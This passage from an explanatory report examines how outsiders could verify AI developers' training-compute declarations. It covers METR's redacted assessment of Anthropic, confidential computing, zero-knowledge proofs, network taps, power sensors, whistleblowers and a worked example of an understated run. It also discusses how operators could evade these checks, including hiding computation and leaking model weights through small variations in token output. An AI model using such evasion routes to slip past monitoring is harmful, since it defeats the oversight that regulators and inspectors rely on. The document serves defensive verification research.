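Open data also lets people check results without an invitation. In the dispute over tropospheric warming, scientists at a separate company found the error in the Alabama group's correction by redoing the calculation with measurements from the same satellites. The stations that traced CFC-11 to eastern China were in South Korea and Japan, so nobody needed China's permission to sample the gas.

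### The American balloon cuts of 2025

A public network still depends on its government's budget. Fujiwara and colleagues recall that weather services began closing radiosonde stations around the early 1990s, as satellite data became more common. The WMO and its partners responded by designating a global set of stations to preserve for climate monitoring.

In early 2025 the US National Weather Service lost many staff to layoffs and early retirement. It stopped launching balloons at Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha in Nebraska and Rapid City in South Dakota. It also cut launches from two a day to one at six stations around the Great Lakes, on the Great Plains and in the Rocky Mountains. Together, this removed 12 of roughly 180 daily launches. American stations are generally closer together than the WMO's required 500 km, so a country can make cuts of this size and still meet the global minimum. In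 August 2025 the service received permission to hire up to 450 people.

Twelve launches are a tiny share of the millions of observations that go into a forecast, but balloons matter more than their number suggests. Forecasters anchor their corrections to satellite data with balloons and with a satellite technique that measures how the air bends navigation signals. With fewer balloons, they have less evidence for telling a drifting satellite instrument from a real change in the air. The cuts were also concentrated in the middle of the country, where forecasters expecting severe storms want to know how temperature and humidity change with height that evening. Without the evening balloon, they have to rely more on the model's estimate.

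A staffing decision by the US government reduced the coverage, even though the government was not trying to hide weather data. Observers of AI compute who depended on one government, or on the AI companies themselves, could lose coverage just as easily.

### Satellite analysts and the European Commission

The nonprofits that study data centres from commercial satellite images come closest to the weather scientists' position. A data centre's owner cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead, and Epoch AI publishes its method, so a critic can buy the same image and recount the cooling fans. But the analysts depend on the company that sells the images, which can refuse a sale, and an image gives them only an upper limit on how much computation the data centre does.

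The European Commission can demand information that the analysts cannot see. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks the same fine as one that breaks its main duties. If the information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

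These powers give the Commission independence of ownership but no instrument for measuring compute. The documents contain the provider's own figures. Access to the model would let an expert count the parameters and so check half of the parameter formula, but the number of training tokens would still come from the provider's records. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so outsiders could not reproduce the Commission's analysis as they can a satellite temperature record. At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held the power to enforce these rules for only four months.

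### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies also admit evaluators by agreement. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also offers evaluators' access as an alternative to publishing information that Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive, such as compute and training information.

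METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access lasted from 12 August to 29 October and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The material covered training metrics, benchmark scores of unreleased models and staff interviews. It also included training compute figures for each area of development, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An outside organisation has therefore seen the kind of data that an observer of training compute would want.

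Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and METR considered most of the alternatives about equally compatible with the data.

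Readers can evaluate the benchmark evidence themselves, but not most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the removed information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

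Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. Readers are in a weaker position than METR to test that conclusion, because they would need to know how fast Anthropic's compute had grown. METR made its own judgment but had no instruments of its own, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. Byrne argues that a reason for not publishing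 the material is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated concern is that competitors would learn something useful, and a committee that kept the report secret would not tell them. The company could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, though White does not say so in the letter. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, a subpoena from the US Congress, which would take the decision away from the company.

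### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

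METR's record is some evidence against the first complaint. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, among other things. In November it published a second critical review alongside its main assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version of the risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed out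 the difference.

The complaint that access can be revoked is harder to answer, because it concerns what the company could do after a finding it could not tolerate. The terms of the agreements also vary. For a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. By November, according to Brinsa, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. That is an improvement, but METR got it through negotiation, and another company could refuse the same terms.

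Relying on a few expert evaluators also creates a risk of shared error. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the Commission and a company's invited evaluator both used METR's methods, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

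*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questions whether anyone is ready to audit AI safety. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that the science has no settled methods, so researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it openly. This objection has less force for training compute, because a declaration of 9 × 10^24 operations is a specific claim. Once a regulator defines which operations count, two competent auditors with the same records should reach nearly the same total.

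### What has to stay secret

AI developers will not publish their records as freely as weather services do. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and states fear that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A detailed power record could show when a company trains models, how often its runs fail and how efficiently it uses its chips. At a military site, even the number of chips may be secret.

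The objection is weaker for the total compute of a single commercial run, which is one number. Meta published this figure for Llama 3, and a developer that files its figure with the Commission has already disclosed it to a regulator. As a compromise modelled on the WMO's division between core and recommended data, developers could publish the total and its definition and show inspectors the detailed records in confidence. Outsiders would then know what to test, although they could not repeat the inspectors' work.

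Less detailed measurements are another option. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, notes that power sensors give a noisy and coarse picture of a data centre. Where the parties fear leaks, this helps protect the operator's secrets, but it also leaves more room for hidden computation.

### Confidential analysis

Harack proposes letting a computer program see the data instead of a person. In *confidential computing*, a processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Two parties can inspect the program beforehand, supply encrypted data, and receive only the result. For training compute, the inputs might be an electricity supplier's meter readings and a developer's training logs. The program could report only whether the two were consistent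 within an agreed margin.

Some of this already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a system in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the approach could be used at scale today. But according to the workshop summary, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, protection against physical attacks is limited, and current systems are generally impractical for training or running the largest models. The last limitation matters less here, because comparing a meter record with a log takes far less computation than training a model.

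Harack concedes that the technology was not designed to resist the United States or China. For agreements between such states, he proposes a data centre under joint supervision. While it worked, the party under inspection would publish a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code calculated from its data that reveals nothing about the data. If the party later brought altered data to the joint centre, the data would not match the code.

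A commitment proves that nobody changed the data afterwards, but it does not prove that the data were true. An operator could commit to a false log, and the confidential program would still process it correctly. The method also would not have solved the problem of METR's redactions, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR had to use judgement. A program is much better suited to checking a total than to making such judgements.

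### Proofs that reveal only the result

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations without disclosing the model's design, but nobody could do this for a leading model in 2026. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) lists what existing systems can prove.

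| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a trained model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One use of a trained model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

A full training run can have a million steps or more. At 250 seconds each, a million proofs made one after another would take about eight years, and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. These systems also convert the model's arithmetic into a simpler form, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

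Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the arithmetic the chips actually performed. To save time, it would prove only a sample of the steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, its training data and its starting parameters.
2. During training, the chips calculate commitments to selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes them.
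3. A network tap, a device that the auditor installs, records a fingerprint of the data passing between machines.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one from a saved copy of the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it matches both the commitments and the tap's record.

Sampling can be effective. If 1% of the steps were false and checking a false step always exposed it, 300 random checks would miss the fraud only about 5% of the time.

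The developer's chips would have to give exactly the same result each time they repeated a calculation, which they normally do not. Enforcing this is the scheme's largest cost. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months from June 2026 and list 13 unsolved problems.

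The design covers only the main training phase of models that use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. These are serious gaps because leading developers already use these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the design can be extended to cover them and does not need to be replaced.

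The network tap is essential because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never happened. The tap can also expose an understated run. Suppose a company commits to the first 9 × 10^24 operations, proves them honestly, and then keeps training the model to 3 × 10^25. Every proof would be valid, but if the company continued on the same machines, the tap would record traffic that no declared step explained. If it moved the model to another cluster, the auditor could discover the extra training only by checking whether the released model matched the last committed copy.

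## Several observers of one declared run

Network taps, power meters and satellite images each give only part of the evidence about a training run, so an inspector would want to combine them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six "layers". They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the operator did the work it declared, that this work follows the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. A layer is a set of similar methods that could perform all four tasks alone if engineers fully developed it, so each extra layer serves as a backup.

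An operator that wants to cheat will choose the task observers do worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest task. For an understated run, the critical task is usually confirming that the declared chips did nothing else. The proposal covers runs that use thousands of chips for months. In its worst case, the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user all collude against the inspector.

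### Security features inside the chips

In the on-chip layer, the AI chips report on their own work. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording the code, the data and the resulting model. It could also keep a protected count of the certificates, so that the operator could not secretly delete one. In a stricter version, the chip would not run work that broke the rules.

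Parts of this exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which includes secure boot, and developers have released a limited system for signing certificates. Security is the weakness. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

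Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. If engineers could make them robust, this layer would give the most precise results, because inspectors would have direct evidence of the code and data instead of inferring them from outside.

### Taps, sensors and repeated calculations

Two further layers use separate devices, which engineers could design for security and add to existing chips. One layer uses network taps. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* notes that stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use these taps. For example, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

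AI clusters are harder to tap. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Connections between individual chips carry about ten times as much, often over proprietary hardware that engineers would have to redesign. Taps would therefore record random samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to use those samples to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

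If an operator says that its chips are not training a model, inspectors could limit the chips' network traffic instead of analysing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the updates that groups must exchange to train a large model together.

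The analogue-sensor layer uses instruments such as power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation. The simplest method counts chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The inspector assumes the highest realistic utilisation and asks about any chip-hours left over. The inspector can instead estimate operations from power use, the method whose limits Kimpson and colleagues measured, or compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce.

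Sensors cannot show that the declared work was genuine, so the inspector also has to re-run randomly chosen stretches between saved copies of the model. This works well if the operator has falsified many stretches, but a single gap is harder to find. Suppose the operator saves 1,000 copies and removes one long period of training from the record. Twenty random checks would have only about a 2% chance of including the gap. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding quick tests of every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's parameters.

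### Recording all traffic into and out of a cluster

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Their gateway would work as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as arbitrary numbers in the packet's header. The operator and the inspector jointly generate the replacement values, so neither can choose them.
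2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send a message through the gaps between them.
3. It calculates a *hash* of the contents, a short code that serves as a cryptographic commitment, and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
4. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving.
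5. Later, the inspector chooses hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data, and a secure facility repeats the computation that generated them.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would expose the fraud 96% of the time.

The gateway makes it difficult to get the results of hidden computation out, and it creates a lasting record of any model that leaves. An inspector could then require the declared training history to end in exactly that model. The gateway does not prevent hidden computation or count operations.

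The largest remaining leak is through the AI's own output. Because of small differences in chip arithmetic, repeating a calculation does not always produce the same words, and an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips generating text at full speed could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect that exact replay could prevent most of this leakage. Faking hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

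The design also requires guards and sensors to rule out other routes, such as radio signals or messages sent through the power lines. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but the team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

The other three layers depend on people. Large training runs involve many employees. The published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them who knew the true number of training tokens could contradict a false declaration.

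In a whistleblower programme, the company would regularly send all relevant employees to an office run by the inspectors, so that nobody would stand out by going. The employees would compare the declaration with what they knew, and could receive a reward for reporting a violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already offers such rewards, and awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

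Interviews could also expose employees who did not intend to report anything, because people who agree to lie may give inconsistent answers. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the operator's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, though other countries may find such evidence hard to check.

These methods need little new technology and could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblowing and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less certain, because an operator could share the secret only with a small, loyal group and keep them under surveillance. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer employees may need to know it.

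### Cloud records and satellite images

This scheme does not treat cloud companies' usage records as a separate layer, because in its worst case inspectors cannot trust the cloud company. A regulator checking a commercial developer may have more reason to trust the cloud company. Cloud companies normally bill by the chip-hour, so their records should show who rented the chips, how many and for how long. Erben and colleagues count these companies among the outsiders who could check a declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring them to report suspected violations, so that a company that failed to report an obvious violation would itself come under suspicion.

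Satellite images are among 15 methods that Baker and colleagues class as supplementary, along with financial audits and information from suppliers. A method is supplementary if it cannot complete any of the four tasks or if an operator could clearly avoid it. An operator can hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building, and an image of a known site does not show what its chips are computing. But hiding a data centre from satellites usually takes more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

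### What could defeat several layers at once

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". The layers use different kinds of evidence, but a single cause could still make several of them fail.

A *shared chip supplier* is one such cause. A supplier that helped the operator could weaken the security features and also publish a false peak rate. If the chips were 20% faster than stated, every estimate based on chip-hours would be about 17% too low. The inspector's re-run could also fail if it used the same supplier's chips.

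Cankaya argues that rival states should each use their own equipment and require the results to match, rather than try to agree on a single trusted chip, because an attacker can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope might miss. This works only if the equipment comes from different suppliers and does not share flaws. Inspectors could still use an untrusted chip for heavy calculations by giving it the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so that the chip could not simply return that answer.

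An operator that is also the cloud provider controls both the usage records and the building that houses the meters. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains models. To check such a company, an inspector would need outside sources, such as the electricity supplier's meter or the chip factory's records.

A state that controls both the staff and the site could undermine both whistleblowing and interviews by threatening employees or rehearsing their answers. It could also restrict inspectors' visits, which protect the taps and meters from tampering. Foreign intelligence would depend less on the state's permission, although secrecy and surveillance would still make it harder to gather.

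The layers also share some methods. The sensor layer uses re-running, and the tap layer may too, so a successful way of faking it could weaken both. Chips that refuse forbidden work help only if someone has first found both the factories that make them and any older chips that lack the feature.

Some connections between layers help the inspector. Attacking the on-chip layer by changing a chip's design would normally involve many people at the manufacturer, who could become whistleblowers.

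A common cause of failure can greatly raise the chance that all six layers miss a violation. Nobody has measured the failure rates of these layers, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the layers fail independently, all six will miss it about 0.07% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that something disables all six together, the total chance of missing the violation rises to slightly over 10%, and adding a seventh layer with the same vulnerability would hardly reduce it.

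### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. The cluster's capacity is

100,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 × 10^26 operations

At 40% utilisation, the run uses 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The company declares 9.3 × 10^25, which is 30% of the true figure and just below the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York.

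*Satellite images* would put a ceiling on the run's compute. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, the site needs about 174 MW of IT power, using Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment. If the estimate from the images were off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the site could hold between 71,000 and 140,000 chips, enough for 5.6 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 operations. *Chip records* from the manufacturer could narrow this to 7.8 × 10^26. The false declaration is well below all of these ceilings, so it is consistent with both sources.

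*Usage records* would show that this company used the chips for 216 million chip-hours over those 90 days. At the usual utilisation of 20 to 60%, that implies between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations, so the declaration now looks too low. At 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for only 65 million of those chip-hours, leaving 151 million unexplained.

The company could say that its utilisation was only 12%, or that it used most of the hours for something else. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, a claim an inspector might reasonably doubt.

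*Re-running* the declared program on the inspector's chips would test the claim of low utilisation. If it reached about 40% utilisation there, the company would have to explain why it ran so slowly on the company's own chips. This would be strong evidence against the claim but not proof, since a small test cluster cannot reproduce all the delays of coordinating 100,000 chips.

Suppose the company then corrects its declaration to 3.1 × 10^26. The inspector still needs to know whether the chips did anything else. Power readings can put an upper limit on hidden work, which Kimpson and colleagues express as β, a share of the machine's capacity. The table applies their highest values of β to this cluster. Each row keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

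| What the inspector knows or assumes | Highest β | Hidden operations the readings could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter, genuine declared work, checked number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Clock setting and memory location known, declared work re-run | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work needs as much energy per operation as real language-model work | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Chips loaded and working throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

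The table extends a result for a single A100 to a whole site, which Kimpson and colleagues do not do. Their figures include every operation the chips execute, so the declared total would have to be counted the same way. Each β is the maximum across all amounts of declared work, so the limit for this particular run could be lower.

Under the strictest condition, hidden work could be up to about 15% of the declared total, which is still above the European threshold. If the figures did apply to a whole site, power readings and re-running together could check the size of the main run fairly well. But the company could still have trained a second, smaller model that European law would presume to pose systemic risk. The inspector would need other evidence to rule that out, such as the gateway's record or a report from an employee.

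### Weighting the estimates

An observer with several estimates of the same run may want to combine them into one. The standard method is *inverse-variance weighting*, which gives more weight to more precise estimates. If estimate i has standard uncertainty u_i, then

weight of estimate i = (1 / u_i²) / (sum of 1 / u² over all estimates)

combined uncertainty = 1 / √(sum of 1 / u² over all estimates)

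Data assimilation uses the same rule to weigh a balloon reading against a forecast.

The calculation for compute again uses logarithms. Before the company corrected its declaration, the observer might have estimated 3.4 × 10^26 operations from usage records, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, and 2.6 × 10^26 from power, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.6. The estimate from usage records has a weight of 66%, and the estimate from power has a weight of 34%. The combined estimate is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, with an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.3.

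This uncertainty is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose the observer took both the typical utilisation and the energy per operation from the same test runs. If those runs were unrepresentative, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. For two estimates with correlation ρ and weights w₁ and w₂, the combined variance is

u² = w₁²u₁² + w₂²u₂² + 2ρw₁w₂u₁u₂

With a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty rises to a factor of about 1.4, so the second estimate adds almost nothing to the first. In an extreme case, if the observer counted the usage-record estimate as four separate estimates, the formula for independent estimates would reduce its uncertainty from a factor of 1.4 to 1.18 without any new evidence.

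Ceilings should not be included in the average. The site's capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 is an upper limit on the run's compute, not an estimate of it, so including it would pull the average upwards. An observer with several reliable ceilings should use the lowest.

The company's declaration should stay out of the average too. If the company claimed that its false figure of 9.3 × 10^25 was accurate to within a factor of 1.1, the formula would give it 89% of the weight, and the average would be 1.06 × 10^26, close to what the company declared.

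The observer should instead compare the declaration with the combined estimate. The gap is 4.2 times the combined uncertainty if the observer's two estimates are independent and 3.5 times if their correlation is 0.5. Both exceed the limit of three, so the declaration is inconsistent with the combined estimate. But the uncertainties in this test are for ordinary workloads. A company could make the power estimate wrong by much more than a factor of 1.6 by deliberately running an unusual workload.
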